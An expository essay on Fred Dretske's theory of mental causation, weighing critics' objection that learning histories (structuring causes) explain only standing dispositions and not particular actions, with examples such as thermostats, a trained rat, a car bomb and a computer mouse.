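# Do learning histories explain particular actions or only standing dispositions?

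## What are triggering and structuring causes?

The American philosopher Fred Dretske put forward one of the best-known theories of mental causation, or how beliefs, desires and other mental states affect what a body does, in his book *Explaining Behavior* (1988). In his view, an agent's beliefs explain its behavior because of what happened while the agent was learning, when some state inside it came to produce a certain movement. Dretske called whatever set up this link between state and movement the structuring cause. The triggering cause is the event that sets the process off on a given occasion.

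Critics objected that a learning history explains only a standing disposition, which is a lasting tendency to respond in a certain way to certain conditions. They argued that it does not explain a particular action, meaning one act by one agent at one time. A similar question arises for artificial neural networks, because engineers train a network first and it produces its outputs afterwards. Judging the dispute requires understanding Dretske's theory in some detail, and that theory starts from a problem about meaning.

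### The problem about meaning

*Prospects for Animal Models of Mental Representation* (Lockery and Stich, 1989) introduces the problem with a man called Fred, who gets up from the living room and walks into the kitchen. The common-sense explanation is that Fred wanted a drink and believed he could get one there. But Fred also walked into the kitchen because his muscles contracted, and they contracted because nerve impulses reached them from the brain and spinal cord. A finished biology would presumably account for every contraction. Dretske feared that this would leave nothing for Fred's beliefs and desires to explain. He accepted the biology but wanted to show that both explanations could be true at once.

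If Fred's belief is a state of his brain, biologists will find it among the causes of his walking. Dretske agreed that beliefs are physical states with physical effects, but he thought this left open whether a belief's meaning makes any difference to those effects. He gave the example of a soprano whose high-pitched singing shatters a glass. Her words mean something, but the same sounds would have shattered the glass even if they had meant nothing. Similarly, Fred's brain state could move his legs through its electrical and chemical properties, and the fact that it is about a beer in the fridge could make no difference to where they go.

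The worry is harder to dismiss because the content of a belief (what the belief is about) seems to depend on things outside the head. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Mental Causation* illustrates this with Dretske's example of a vending machine. A coin is a quarter because of its history (a United States mint produced it), but the machine reacts only to features the coin has in itself, such as its size and weight, so a good counterfeit would work equally well. If brains resemble vending machines in this respect, each part of a brain reacts only to the physical features of the signals that reach it. What those signals are about depends on how they relate to the surroundings, and it is hard to see how that relation could affect anything inside the brain.

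Dretske rejected the view, held by some philosophers, that beliefs make behavior intelligible without causing any of it. As Bij de Weg recounts in *Dretske and the causality of reasons*, Dretske held in a 1989 paper that any theory on which a thing's meaning is causally irrelevant "can be rejected at the outset". He looked for a way in which the fact *that* a state has a meaning could be causally relevant to what the state does, because a meaning itself is not an event with a place and a date and so cannot make anything happen.

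### Two kinds of cause

Dretske's solution depends on separating two kinds of cause that people often confuse. Ludwig (1993), in *Dretske on Explaining Behavior*, explains the distinction with the thermostat in his house, which turns on the heater when the temperature drops below 68 degrees Fahrenheit. When the heater comes on one cold evening, the fall in temperature is the triggering cause. But the fall in temperature did not cause the thermostat to control the heater rather than the washing machine or nothing at all. Somebody connected the two, perhaps years earlier, and what that person did is the structuring cause.

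Lockery and Stich's example shows the contrast more clearly because it involves a connection nobody would expect. Guests are sitting in a friend's house on a warming day when the garage door opens. The rising temperature bent a strip of two metals in a thermostat on the wall, the bent strip closed a circuit, and current flowed to the door's motor. This explanation would still leave the guests puzzled, because they would not know why anyone had connected a thermostat to a garage door. Perhaps the friend found that opening the door cools the house, wanted to let the dog out in warm weather, or did it as a joke. More detail about the physics of the strip or the motor would not help the guests choose between these answers.

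A structuring cause contributes to the same effect as the triggering cause. Ludwig points out that the electrician's work and the drop in temperature both cause the heater to come on this evening. The electrician's work contributes by creating a condition without which the drop would not have turned the heater on. He adds that the same work was also a triggering cause of the thermostat's becoming connected to the heater. So an event is a structuring cause only relative to a type of effect and to a background condition that the trigger needs in order to produce that effect.

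Dretske kept the distinction for the rest of his career and wrote a handbook chapter on it, *Triggering and Structuring Causes* (2010). His earlier paper *Psychological vs. biological explanations of behavior* (2004) defines structuring causes as events that cause a triggering cause to produce its effect. In its example, moving a computer's mouse triggers the movement of the cursor, and the hardware and programming conditions are the structuring causes. The example does not quite fit the definition, because the hardware and program are conditions present when the mouse moves, rather than a past event like the electrician's visit. It is clearer to keep "structuring cause" for whatever earlier event or fact made the system as it is, and to treat the present wiring or program as its result. Much of the later argument is about whether the past still explains anything once the present wiring is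 known.

### Behavior as a process

Almost everything, including a thermostat, has a trigger and a history. To apply this distinction to beliefs, Dretske needed a view of what behavior is.

Most behavior involves bodily movement, but a body can move without its owner doing anything. If Clyde pushes Bonnie's arm, or an experimenter lifts a rat's paw, neither Bonnie nor the rat has acted. Lockery and Stich use these cases to illustrate Dretske's distinction between such movements and genuine behavior, in which an important part of the movement's cause lies inside the animal. Dretske identified behavior with the whole process in which an internal state, C, causes a bodily movement, M, rather than with the movement itself. The movement is only the end of that process and the part an onlooker can see.

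Ludwig shows that this distinction matters by comparing two ordinary questions, "Why did my arm rise?" and "Why did I raise my arm?" If I raise my arm, it rises, but it can also rise because someone else lifts it. Someone who asks why my arm rose wants to know the cause of an event, and an account of nerves and muscles is a complete answer. On Dretske's reading, someone who asks why I raised it is asking about a larger process, in which a state of mine made the arm go up.

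The physical properties of C explain the movement M, while what C is about can help to explain why C causes M. These explanations don't compete, because they answer different questions. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy classes this as a dual explanandum strategy (an explanandum is the thing to be explained). In such strategies, the mental and physical properties of a state explain different things, so neither makes the other redundant.

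A philosopher could accept Dretske's definition of behavior as C's causing M and still hold that reasons trigger this process. Dretske ruled this out with a separate claim, that someone who wants to know the agent's reasons is "always looking for a structuring cause". The word "always" makes this a strong claim, and most objections to his theory bear on it. In a passage that Bij de Weg quotes at length, a duke stands up because a queen has entered the room. Her entry is the trigger. It causes the duke to believe that the queen is entering, and this belief makes him stand. To ask why the belief has that effect on him and not some other is to ask for a structuring cause.

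Bij de Weg doubts that the duke and the thermostat belong together, and argues from Dutch. English uses "because" for both, but Dutch uses *doordat* for the thermostat and *aangezien* for the duke. *Doordat* does not fit where the speaker is clearly giving a reason, and *aangezien* does not fit where the speaker is clearly giving a cause. He concludes that reasons are not a kind of cause in the narrow sense. The evidence shows that speakers distinguish reasons from other causes, but it hardly shows that reasons are not causes, since a language may well have a special word for causes that consist in somebody's seeing a point in doing something. Dretske tries to explain what sets such causes apart.

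### Indication and representation

A better objection to the thermostat example is that its structuring cause is a person with beliefs and purposes, and beliefs are what the theory is supposed to explain. Dretske needed a case in which an internal state comes to control a movement because of how it relates to the outside world, without a designer arranging the connection. He built this case from a much simpler notion than belief, which he called indication.

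Roughly, one condition indicates another when the two reliably go together. Lockery and Stich give the example of a tree whose fifth ring is much wider than the rest, which indicates that the tree grew more vigorously in its fifth year than in any other. Nobody has to read the ring for this to be so. Dretske's own definition, as Ludwig states it, is stricter than a strong correlation. Where F is some condition in the surroundings, C indicates F just in case the probability of F given C is one, as long as certain background conditions stay fixed:

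P(F | C) = 1

A single state indicates many things at once. If the tree grew in a dry region, its wide ring also indicates a year of high rainfall. An electric fuel gauge indicates both how much fuel is in the tank and how hard the tank is pulling on the bolts that hold it to the car. Indication also cannot be false. Rupert, in *Representation and Mental Representation*, explains this with an animal that sometimes mistakes horses for cows. Some state in its brain occurs when a cow is present and sometimes when only a horse is, so by the definition that state never indicated cows. It indicates that a cow, a horse, or anything else that can set it off is present.

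Unlike indication, a belief can be mistaken, so Dretske used the idea of a function to get from indication to representation. A state represents F when it has acquired the function of indicating F. Things can fail to perform their functions, as a heart or a fuel gauge can, so the state may occur when F is absent, and it then misrepresents. A fuel gauge gets its function from people, who care about the fuel and not about the bolts. The metal strip in a thermostat gets its function from an engineer, who put it there because its curvature varies with the temperature. Dretske proposed that learning can give states inside an animal their functions, as the engineer does for the strip.

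### The rat and the lever

His model is operant conditioning, learning in which a reward depends on what the animal does. Lockery and Stich's version has a rat in a cage with a light and a lever.

Whenever the light comes on at the start of training, the rat goes into an internal state, C, that indicates the light. This happens before the rat has learned anything, because C is part of how its eyes and brain respond to light. C does not yet make the rat press the lever. The rat's brain also has states that indicate other features of the cage, and these have no connection with the lever either.

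The experimenter has arranged for food to arrive only when the rat presses the lever while the light is on. Eventually the rat happens to do this and gets food. Over repeated trials, C gradually begins to cause the pressing movement, M. Other internal states do not come to cause M, because the conditions they indicate make no difference to whether pressing brings food.

Dretske called this change recruitment. Training has recruited C as a cause of M because of what C indicates. Lockery and Stich support the "because" by claiming that if the reward had not depended on the light, the internal state that indicates the light would not have come to control the lever-pressing movement. An explanation of why C now causes M therefore has to mention that C indicated the light. A relation between a brain state and the outside world helps to explain what the brain state does, without an engineer having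 to notice and use the relation.

According to Dretske, C acquires a function in the same step. Someone connected the thermostat's strip to the furnace because it indicates temperature, and that gave the strip the function of indicating temperature. Likewise, training connected C to the paw because C indicated the light, and that gave C the function of indicating the light. C now represents the light and can misrepresent it. Suppose that after training, a reflection from a window puts the rat into C while the light is off, and the rat presses. Under the new conditions, C no longer indicates that the light is on, but it still has the function of indicating that, so the rat has made a mistake. Learning also narrows what a state is about. In Rupert's example, the state that indicates "cow or horse" comes to represent only cows if cows made the animal's movements succeed while it was learning.

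Dretske was willing to call a state like the trained rat's C a belief, or at least a simple forerunner of one. He adopted the idea that a belief is a map by which an agent steers from the philosophers Frank Ramsey and David Armstrong. C qualifies because it carries information about the surroundings and the rat's movements now depend on it. Critics have strongly challenged Dretske on whether the pressing is explained by C's *meaning* or only by the fact that C indicated something before it had a meaning.

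An ordinary explanation by reasons cites desire as well as belief. Fred would not have gone to the kitchen if he had not wanted a drink, and a trained rat with a full stomach may not press the lever. Desire enters Dretske's account twice, first during learning and again at the moment of action. During learning, food could strengthen the link between C and M only because the rat was so constituted that getting food strengthens such links. Ludwig reports that Dretske identified a pure desire for a result R with this tendency for a link to form between an indicator and M when M brings about R while the indicator is active. A desire for food is thus part of the structuring explanation, alongside what C indicates. At the moment of action, in Bij de Weg's summary, C leads to M only if the right motivational state is also present, which for the rat is hunger. A thermostat's setting is a rough counterpart,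 since a reading of 65 degrees turns on the furnace only if someone has set the desired temperature higher.

This schematic picture of learning makes assumptions about real brains. Lockery and Stich compared it with the neurobiology of 1989 and found that it fit rather well. Physiologists had long known of states in the nervous system that vary with features of a stimulus, which is roughly what C has to do. They also knew that stimulating suitable regions of the brain and spinal cord can produce simple movements, so there were candidates for the source of M. How operant conditioning links C to the source of M was still largely unknown, so Lockery and Stich relied there on work on classical conditioning, in which the reward follows a stimulus whatever the animal does. They thought Dretske's notion of representation was useful for animal psychology but a poor model of human belief.

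### Two questions about one press

Suppose that the training is over. At noon the light comes on, and a hungry rat presses the lever. Someone asks why.

The person may want to know what made the rat press just then. A triggering explanation traces the light's effects from the retina to the state C and on to the muscles of the paw. A full version would describe the link between C and M as it is at noon, as one component of the mechanism, but would not have to mention how the link got there. This explains why the rat pressed at noon and not at five to twelve, when the light was off.

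Or the person may have seen the light come on and the press follow, and still wonder why the light made the rat press rather than do something else. Another rat, rewarded for pulling a chain when the light was on, would have pulled a chain at noon. The two rats differ in their training, so the answer has to cite it. In this rat's training, pressing brought food when the light was on, and C indicated the light. This structuring explanation accounts for why C causes M and not some other movement, and it applies equally to the press at noon and to every other press the light has produced since the training ended. *Can mental representations be triggering causes?* (Figdor, 2003) describes as widespread the resulting complaint that Dretske explained why a type of state causes a type of movement, when his readers wanted an explanation of each particular act.

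## What do Horgan and Baker say is left unexplained?

Philosophers often link this complaint with Terence Horgan and Lynne Rudder Baker, who both published papers on Dretske's theory in 1991. In "Actions, Reasons, and the Explanatory Role of Content", Horgan objected that an agent's learning explains why the agent is wired as it is, but not why it acted on a given occasion. The paper appeared in *Dretske and His Critics*, which includes Dretske's reply.

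Baker (1991), in *Dretske on the explanatory role of belief*, is often cited for the same objection, but her criticism has another side, which Richardson (1996) discusses in a chapter of *Meaning, Functions, and the Promise of Indicator Semantics* about a charge of circularity. Roughly, the charge is that a state's meaning is supposed to explain its link to a movement, but on Dretske's theory the state doesn't have that meaning until the link exists. This would be a problem for Dretske even if nobody asked about particular actions.

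In *Content and causation*, Baker (1995) later treats Dretske's theory as one version of what she calls the Standard View, which holds that beliefs are internal states. Supporters of this view need to show how a physical state can have content in a way that lets the belief explain what a person does. Baker examines attempts by William Lycan, Jerry Fodor and Dretske, and concludes that all three face technical difficulties that "seem insoluble". She therefore doubted that anyone had shown how brain states could be beliefs that explain what people do, which is a broader doubt than whether Dretske had explained single acts.

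The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists both 1991 papers among the early responses to Dretske. It also raises the problem about particular actions, but doesn't credit it to either paper.

### The argument in steps

The objection about particular actions has a simple form, though neither Horgan nor Baker is committed to this exact wording:

1. An agent's reasons explain why the agent did a particular thing at a particular time.
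2. A structuring cause explains why an internal state C is linked to a movement M.
3. The link between C and M existed before the agent acted.
4. So a structuring cause does not explain why the agent acted.

If this is right, reasons cannot be structuring causes, and Dretske's theory is about something other than reasons.

The conclusion does not follow from the three premises as they stand. Suppose a plumber forgets to connect the waste pipe under a kitchen sink. Months later someone runs the tap, and the kitchen floods. The gap existed long before the flood, but the plumber's mistake clearly helps explain the flood. Dretske's structuring causes, such as the electrician's visit in Ludwig's thermostat example, help explain later events in a similar way.

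The critics therefore need a further premise to show why explaining the link between C and M does not help to explain an act that depends on it. There are at least three candidates. The first is that the link is general and the act is a single event. The second is that the learning is over by the time the agent acts. The third is that the learning explains only why the agent has a disposition, not why the agent exercised it. People often treat these as one premise, but each can succeed or fail separately.

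### What people ask for when they ask why

The first premise also needs support, because Dretske denied that a request for reasons is a request for a trigger. Ludwig argues that if Dretske is right, people who ask why someone did something are asking about that person's learning history. Ludwig finds this implausible, since we are not usually interested in people's distant past when we ask why they are behaving as they are.

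In one of his examples, someone is asked, "Why did you open the window?" He answers that he wanted some fresh air and thought opening the window would help. This is a complete and ordinary answer, and it does not mention how he learned about windows. If he had described the childhood experiences that taught him that open windows let in air, the questioner would probably have thought he had misunderstood the question.

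This is good evidence about what people have in mind, but it does not settle what their answers depend on. If a shop gives a woman a discount because she is a veteran, the explanation depends on her past, since being a veteran requires having served. The cashier can give this explanation without caring when or where she served. A belief's content might similarly depend on the believer's history, even if people who mention the belief never think about that history.

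Ludwig's stronger example removes the learning history altogether. Suppose you became convinced that someone had existed for only five minutes. Ludwig thinks you would still be comfortable explaining that person's behavior by citing his reasons, and he finds this especially clear if the person is you. Even if you became convinced that you had never reached for a glass before, you would still believe that you had reached for this one because you were thirsty. On Dretske's theory, that explanation would have to be wrong, because no learning would have connected your internal states to your movements.

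Ludwig thinks that this alone would justify rejecting the claim that ordinary explanations of action cite structuring causes, but he calls it an intuition and does not rely on it. A supporter of Dretske could answer that we are comfortable citing reasons only because we are used to people who have a past, and that this habit misleads us in such a strange case. The example persuades only someone who trusts their judgment about a person unlike anyone they have met. The conversation about the window avoids this weakness but supports a more modest conclusion.

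People do sometimes want to hear about learning. If a guest at a dinner party raises her hand before she speaks, another guest may ask why, and "I taught in a school for thirty years" is a good answer. The questioner can already see that she wants to speak, and is puzzled that this leads her to raise her hand, so this is a request for a structuring cause. But Dretske held that someone who asks for reasons is *always* looking for a structuring cause, so the critics need only claim that many requests for reasons are not of this kind.

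### Kinds of event and single events

The letters in Dretske's theory are ambiguous. "C" can stand for a type of state, such as the state the rat enters whenever the light comes on, or for a particular instance of it, such as the rat's being in that state at noon today. Ludwig mentions that he uses the letters both ways and relies on context to distinguish them. The question "Why does C cause M?" can therefore be about a regular connection between two types of event or about one particular event causing another.

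According to Figdor's *Can mental representations be triggering causes?*, Dretske's readers wanted to know how a state's content plays a causal role each time such a state causes a particular bodily movement. An account of why states of one type generally cause movements of another type does not obviously explain this.

For the objection to succeed, it must be possible to explain a general fact without explaining the cases that fall under it. This is sometimes possible. Suppose a choir admits only people who can read music. The rule explains why everyone in the choir can read music, because it determines who gets in. But it does not explain why Anna, who sings in the choir, can read music. She learned from her aunt, and would be able to read music even if the choir had never existed.

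The rat's training was different, because it changed this particular rat. If the training had gone differently, this rat would have done something else at noon. So the explanation is about an individual animal, and it is general only in that it covers many presses by that animal. It seems to apply to each press just as an explanation of why a door sticks applies each time someone struggles to open it.

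The objection is more convincing if the connection is unreliable. Suppose the trained rat presses the lever four out of every five times the light comes on when it is hungry. Its training may explain this rate, but the rat had the same training when it sat still, so the training does not explain why it pressed at noon rather than sitting still. Perhaps a noise distracted it the other times. The training still explains why the rat pressed the lever rather than pulling a chain. To show that Dretske left the act unexplained, the critic has to claim that reasons must explain how this occasion differed from others when the agent had the same training but did not act.

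This version also hardly applies to a connection that operates only once. A car's airbag inflates once and then has to be replaced. There is no series of inflations for the engineer's work to explain, and it is natural to say that the work helps explain the one that occurred. A critic who still thinks something is missing must have a different reason, perhaps that the engineer finished work years before the crash.

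### The learning is over

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy presents this version with a pupil called Lilian, who raises her hand because she wants the teacher's attention and believes that raising her hand will get it. On Dretske's view, her belief became a cause of hand-raising while she was learning, because it indicated that raising one's hand in such circumstances is a way to get the teacher's attention.

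But by the time Lilian raises her hand, the relevant processes in her brain already have their structure. If the content of her belief was relevant to anything, it was apparently relevant to what happened during learning. According to the encyclopedia, though, we normally think of mental properties as causally relevant to what is happening when the person acts.

The encyclopedia raises a separate doubt about whether content was relevant even during learning. Lilian's brain states would seem to respond only to the local physical features of other brain states, whatever was happening in the classroom. If so, the outside conditions that her states indicated did not shape the wiring, and Dretske's theory fails at an earlier stage. The objection about particular actions does not depend on this doubt. It applies even if the classroom shaped Lilian's brain exactly as Dretske described, because her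 reason would still have had its effect at the wrong time.

The passage of time cannot be the whole problem, because causes often lie far in the past. Exposure to asbestos can explain someone's cancer decades later. The exposure worked through changes in the person's body, and a doctor who knew the body's exact present state might not predict any better after learning about the exposure. Philosophers would say that the present state *screens off* the exposure, meaning that once the state is known, the exposure makes no further difference to the probability of what happens next. It still seems right to say that asbestos caused the cancer.

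Lilian's present wiring might screen off her learning in the same way. If that does not stop asbestos from explaining a cancer, a critic needs a separate argument that it keeps past learning from explaining an act. The most natural suggestion is that reasons, unlike other causes, must be at work when the agent acts. This is plausible in Lilian's case, since she seems to be guided by her belief as she puts up her hand. But this claim is specific to reasons, and Dretske's opponents cannot infer it just from the fact that the learning came first.

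Ludwig points out that explaining why C came to cause M in the past does not entail that C causes M now, so the history leaves this open too. Suppose that after the rat has learned to press the lever, the experimenter stops giving it food, and over some weeks the light loses its effect. The training still explains why C came to cause M, but the rat no longer presses. An explanation of why the rat pressed at noon must therefore add that the connection had lasted until then.

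Ludwig makes this addition himself when he states Dretske's proposal carefully, so it does not defeat the theory. But it means that the learning history can explain the act only together with a fact about the present. A critic may think that the present fact alone explains the act, while a supporter may reply that the history explains why the present fact holds.

### Having a disposition and exercising it

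A disposition can exist for a long time without having any effect. Suppose a factory cooled a wine glass too quickly and left it brittle. The glass stands in a cupboard for ten years, until one Tuesday somebody knocks it onto the floor and it breaks. The cooling explains why the glass was brittle, but not why it broke on Tuesday, since it was just as brittle on Monday.

Lilian's case looks similar. She has known all morning how to get the teacher's attention, but has kept her hand on the desk. At a quarter past ten she wants to ask a question, and she raises her hand. What she had learned about hand-raising was the same at ten o'clock, so it cannot by itself explain why she acted at a quarter past. Her desire for the teacher's attention can explain this, because it changed. We would also mention this desire if someone asked for her reason.

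This point is different from the one about past and present, though the two are easy to confuse because things usually acquire their dispositions before they exercise them. Sometimes both happen at once. If an electrician connects a thermostat to a heater in a room that is already cold, the heater starts as soon as the wires touch. Explaining why the thermostat is connected to the heater is still different from explaining why the heater is running, because the same connection in a warm room would have left the heater off.

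This version works only if reasons explain why agents exercise their dispositions, and not only why they have them. Ludwig's account of action explanation gives this some support. He says such explanations show, among other things, why a piece of behavior occurred "rather than some other or none". On Dretske's distinction, the structuring cause seems to explain why that behavior occurred rather than some other, and the trigger why it occurred rather than none.

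Lilian's belief about raised hands seems to help explain why she put up her hand rather than whistling, and her desire for attention seems to help explain why she did not go on sitting still. Dretske's theory can allow for the desire's role, since it requires a suitable motivational state at the moment of action, such as the rat's hunger. But if that state is part of Lilian's reason for acting when she did, then her reason is partly what set the process off, and it is hard to maintain that people who ask for reasons are always looking for a structuring cause.

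This is a serious problem for Dretske's "always", but the learning may still partly explain the act. The glass broke on Tuesday partly because it was brittle, and a steel cup would have survived the same fall. Similarly, Lilian's desire for attention would not have led her to raise her hand if she had never learned what raising a hand does. The critics can fairly say that her learning does not explain the act on its own. To conclude that it does not explain the act at all, they would need to show that explaining an act means explaining only why it happened when it did.

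## How did Dretske reply?

Dretske answered his critics in a series of papers between 1990 and 2010. In "Does Meaning Matter?" (1990), he conceded that what a state means does not explain why one particular event causes another. But he still held that it explains why events of one kind cause events of another kind, and that explaining this is enough to explain behavior.

### The concession about single events

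"Does Meaning Matter?" came out a year before the papers by Horgan and Baker. Lalor (1997), in *It Is What You Think*, quotes several of its main claims. One compares beliefs to a brick from Hoboken, New Jersey, that breaks a window. Where the brick came from has nothing to do with why the window broke. The worry is that meaning is irrelevant in the same way, so that my beliefs cause me to act, but the fact that they are beliefs has nothing to do with what I do.

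Dretske accepted this for single events. He argued that the meaning of an internal state cannot explain why the state caused a movement on a particular occasion, because "an event lacking this meaning, but otherwise the same" would have had the same effects in similar circumstances. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he held that a mental event triggers a movement solely because of its intrinsic features.

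Dretske then claimed that meaning matters in another way, by helping to explain why "events of type A, when they occur, cause events of type B". In his book's notation, A is an internal state of type C and B is a movement of type M.

A property that makes no difference on any single occasion can still help explain why something keeps happening. Suppose a collector buys only bricks from Hoboken and keeps them on a shelf above his greenhouse. Now and then one slips off and breaks a pane. A brick from Trenton would break the glass just as easily, but the bricks' origin helps explain why bricks keep breaking this greenhouse, because the collector chose them for it. In Dretske's theory, learning plays the collector's role, because it recruits C for what C indicates.

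Lalor illustrates Dretske's view that behavior is more than bodily movement with an example of two women running. One is fleeing a charging rhinoceros, and the other is running the hundred-yard dash at the Olympics. Their legs might move in exactly the same way, but they are doing different things. The example supports Dretske's view better than it supports the idea that learning makes the difference, since the women also differ in what they see and want at that moment.

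The concession comes very close to granting the critics' objection. Combined with Dretske's account of behavior, it gives this argument:

1. A particular piece of behavior is one event of type C causing one event of type M.
2. What C means does not explain why one event causes another.
3. So what C means does not explain a particular piece of behavior.

The first premise applies Dretske's definition of behavior to a single occasion, and he granted the second in 1990. The argument does not depend on the learning being over by the time the agent acts. Lalor complains that Dretske and other defenders of the causal role of meaning are content to preserve that role for general patterns of behavior and give it up for specific acts.

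Lalor also thinks Dretske did not have to concede this. He describes a man called Thrifty Theo, who wants charcoal briquettes for his grill but doesn't know what they are made of. Theo finds a dealer in the yellow pages and buys some. In a community that used the word for blocks of some other substance, Theo would have wanted that substance and bought it instead. So what his desire is about and what he ends up doing can change together, even if nothing in his brain is different. Dretske could reply that the difference comes from what the dealers stock, and that Theo's arms and legs would move the same way in both communities. The concession would then hold if the effect is a bodily movement, but not if it is buying briquettes.

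### Two problems that Dretske had not separated

According to Ludwig, Dretske acknowledged in his 1991 "Replies", published in the same volume as Horgan's paper, that he had not clearly distinguished two problems his theory might have been meant to solve. Horgan reports in a footnote that Dretske had already said in conversation that he had not distinguished them when he wrote *Explaining Behavior*.

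One worry is competition from neuroscience, which would arise even if the content of a belief depended only on what is inside the head. The other worry is that content seems to be relational, since it depends on things outside the head or in the past. This would be a problem whether or not neuroscience ever fully explains behavior.

In the "Replies", Dretske agreed that his theory should mainly address the problem about relations. The concession of 1990 therefore does less damage to his theory. To show that a relation to the outside world can affect what a brain state does, he needs only one stage in the state's history at which the relation matters, and learning could be that stage. He does not have to show that the relation matters again each time the agent acts. But people still cite beliefs to explain single acts, so the critics' complaint remains even with this narrower aim.

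Dretske had good reason to stop relying on the theory to keep neuroscience from displacing reasons. Ludwig, citing the philosopher Jaegwon Kim, notes that neuroscience can explain structuring as well as triggering. A physiologist could in principle trace every change in the connections between the rat's nerve cells during training, and so explain how C came to cause M. If a complete neural explanation of the press threatens to displace the rat's reasons, so does a complete neural explanation of the link between C and M.

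Ludwig doubts that such explanations have to compete. The solidity of his desk explains why his computer does not sink through it, and so do the electrostatic forces at the two surfaces. Both explanations are correct, because the forces account for the solidity. Dretske could similarly say that C's indicating the light made a difference through the changes in the rat's nerve cells. That defense would be reasonable, but it would no longer depend on reasons and neuroscience explaining different things.

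Ludwig also objects that Dretske's restatement of his aim does not fit the book. In the book, Dretske's only reason for thinking that content depends on relations and history is that content could then explain behavior. He later took that dependence as given and said his aim was to show how content could explain behavior despite it. This is a fair criticism of the book, but other philosophers had independent grounds for thinking that content is relational. In 1979 Tyler Burge argued that what people's thoughts are about depends partly on how their community uses words, and Lalor uses Theo to illustrate that argument. Anyone whom Burge persuades faces the problem about relations, whatever they think of Dretske.

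Dretske also published a short reply to Baker, "How Beliefs Explain", in 1991. Baker had charged that Dretske's account was circular. He answered a similar charge from Ludwig at a conference that year by saying that a state's meaning points to the earlier facts that explain the behavior. Both the charge of circularity and this answer are separate from the complaint about single acts.

### The bomb in the car

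A critic might say that Dretske's structuring causes are only background conditions. A match needs oxygen to light, but we would not normally say that the oxygen caused the fire. If past learning is like the oxygen, it is a poor candidate for an agent's reasons.

According to Ludwig, Dretske's 1993 paper, "Mental Events as Structuring Causes of Behaviour", is clearer than the book about how structuring causes relate to background conditions. The structuring cause brings about the background condition. Suppose a chamber contains no oxygen until a technician pumps some in, and a spark later starts a fire. The oxygen is a background condition, and the technician's pumping it in is the structuring cause. Likewise, the rat's present wiring is a background condition of its pressing the lever, and its training produced that wiring.

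Dretske uses the example of a car bomb to show how important a structuring cause can be. Someone wires a bomb to a car's ignition, and it explodes when the driver later turns the key. Planting the bomb is the structuring cause, and turning the key is the triggering cause. If the police ask what caused the explosion, it would be absurd to tell them only that the driver turned the key.

The bomb is more useful against the critics than the thermostat because, like the airbag, it goes off only once. The police want to know about one explosion, and the planting of the bomb helps to explain it, so a structuring cause can explain a single event.

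The example also suggests that Dretske conceded more in 1990 than his argument required. He argued that meaning does not explain what happens on a single occasion, because an otherwise identical event without that meaning would have had the same effects. But if an identical bomb had ended up in the car by accident, turning the key would have set it off too, and the planting still explains the actual explosion. The comparison shows only that the bomb, once in the car, works the same way however it got there. Similarly, the fact that C indicated the light during training could help explain the press at noon, even if C moves the rat's paw entirely through its physical properties.

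The plumber who forgot to connect the waste pipe did not want a flood, but his mistake still helps explain it. This suggests that blame is not our only reason for singling out the bomber, though it probably affects which cause we mention first.

A more serious limitation of the bomb example is that the explosion is surprising, because turning a key normally starts an engine. We want to know why there was an explosion at all, and the planting of the bomb explains that. If the police wanted to know why the bomb went off at eight rather than nine, they would need to find out when the driver usually left for work. Many questions about ordinary actions are more like this one. We already know that Lilian raises her hand when she wants to ask the teacher something, but we may want to know what she wanted to ask just then.

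The bomb example also makes it harder to separate the two things Dretske wanted to explain. Planting the bomb helps explain both the explosion and why turning the key caused it. If learning is similar, it helps explain both the bodily movement M and the process of C's causing M, so reasons and nerves would both explain the movement. This matters for the dispute with Kim, who held, roughly, that we should not accept two complete and independent explanations of the same thing. *An Argument for a Quasi-Dretskian Approach to Causal Explanation* (Maestrello, 2013) compares Kim's principle with Dretske's 1993 paper and concludes that Dretske's theory has flawed assumptions but is still valuable for explaining certain events. The bomb example suggests that Dretske may not need to separate the two things entirely. Planting the bomb and turning the key do not compete as explanations of the explosion,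 because neither is complete without the other.

### The mouse and the cursor

In 1996 Dretske addressed a different difficulty concerning behavior that an agent has never performed. He returned to the basic distinction in 2004, using the example of a computer mouse and its cursor.

By 2004, Dretske had built his 1990 concession into his statement of the theory. In the 2004 paper, he defines a triggering cause as something that comes before an effect and is regularly followed by it. He still insists that facts about what a state represents are among the causes of behavior, and sets out to show that they can be structuring causes "even though biological events trigger the behavior".

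Dretske's later wording also helps him. In 1990 he wrote about types of event, but in 2004 he says that a structuring cause makes a triggering cause produce its effect, which could describe a single occasion. Suppose somebody changes the settings on a colleague's computer as a joke, so that the cursor goes left when the mouse goes right. The colleague moves the mouse to the right, sees the cursor go left, and switches the machine off in annoyance. The joke explains that one movement of the cursor, even though there was never another like it.

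But the mouse example also raises a difficulty that is not apparent in the bomb and thermostat examples, which is that a triggering cause can settle which effect occurs as well as when it occurs. Turning the key either sets off the bomb or does not, but a hand can move a mouse in any direction, and the cursor moves accordingly. The programming is the same whether the cursor goes to the top of the screen or the bottom, so the movement of the hand, not the programming, explains which way it went.

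Actions are often like this. A visitor to a museum turns left because a sign says the café is on the left. If the sign had said it was on the right, she would have turned right. She learned to read and follow signs long ago, and this learning would have been the same in either case. Dretske could say that the sign triggered a belief, and that her learning explains why this belief made her turn left. This is a reasonable account of how she came to respond to signs as she does. But she went left rather than right because of the belief she had just formed, and her learning does not explain why she formed that belief rather than its opposite.

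Dretske's 2010 handbook chapter still presents triggering and structuring explanations as a pair. Under either restatement, we still have to decide whether a structuring explanation applies to each act or only to the disposition behind it.

### From the link to the single press

Dretske's main reply to the critics follows from his definition of behavior. In the 1990 paper, as Lalor quotes it, he says that to explain an animal's behavior is to explain A's causing B, rather than A or B alone. Doing this may require citing the "historical and relational facts" on which the meaning of A depends. In the letters of his book, the reply is:

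1. Behavior is C's causing M.
2. The fact that C indicated F during learning explains why C causes M.
3. So the fact that C indicated F during learning explains the behavior.

This reply works only if "C's causing M" means the same thing throughout, but the phrase can mean either the standing link between C and M or the particular event at noon. Learning clearly explains the link, but the critics are asking what explains the event at noon.

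Training can explain why an animal has a disposition without explaining a particular action. Suppose an experimenter has implanted a wire that carries the signal from C directly to the muscles of the rat's paw, faster than the rat's own nerves can. At noon the light comes on, the rat goes into C, and the wire makes the paw press the lever. The rat still has the link it acquired in training, and its training explains why it has that link. But the training does not explain this press, because the link played no part in it.

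Dretske therefore needs to add that C caused M at noon because the learned link was in place. Ludwig includes this step in his description of structuring explanations, which explain why one event causes another by explaining why the system has the structure that makes this happen. The added claim is true of an ordinary trained rat. If the rat had not acquired the link, the light would still have come on, but the paw would not have moved. So the rat's training helps explain the single press at noon as well as its general tendency to press.

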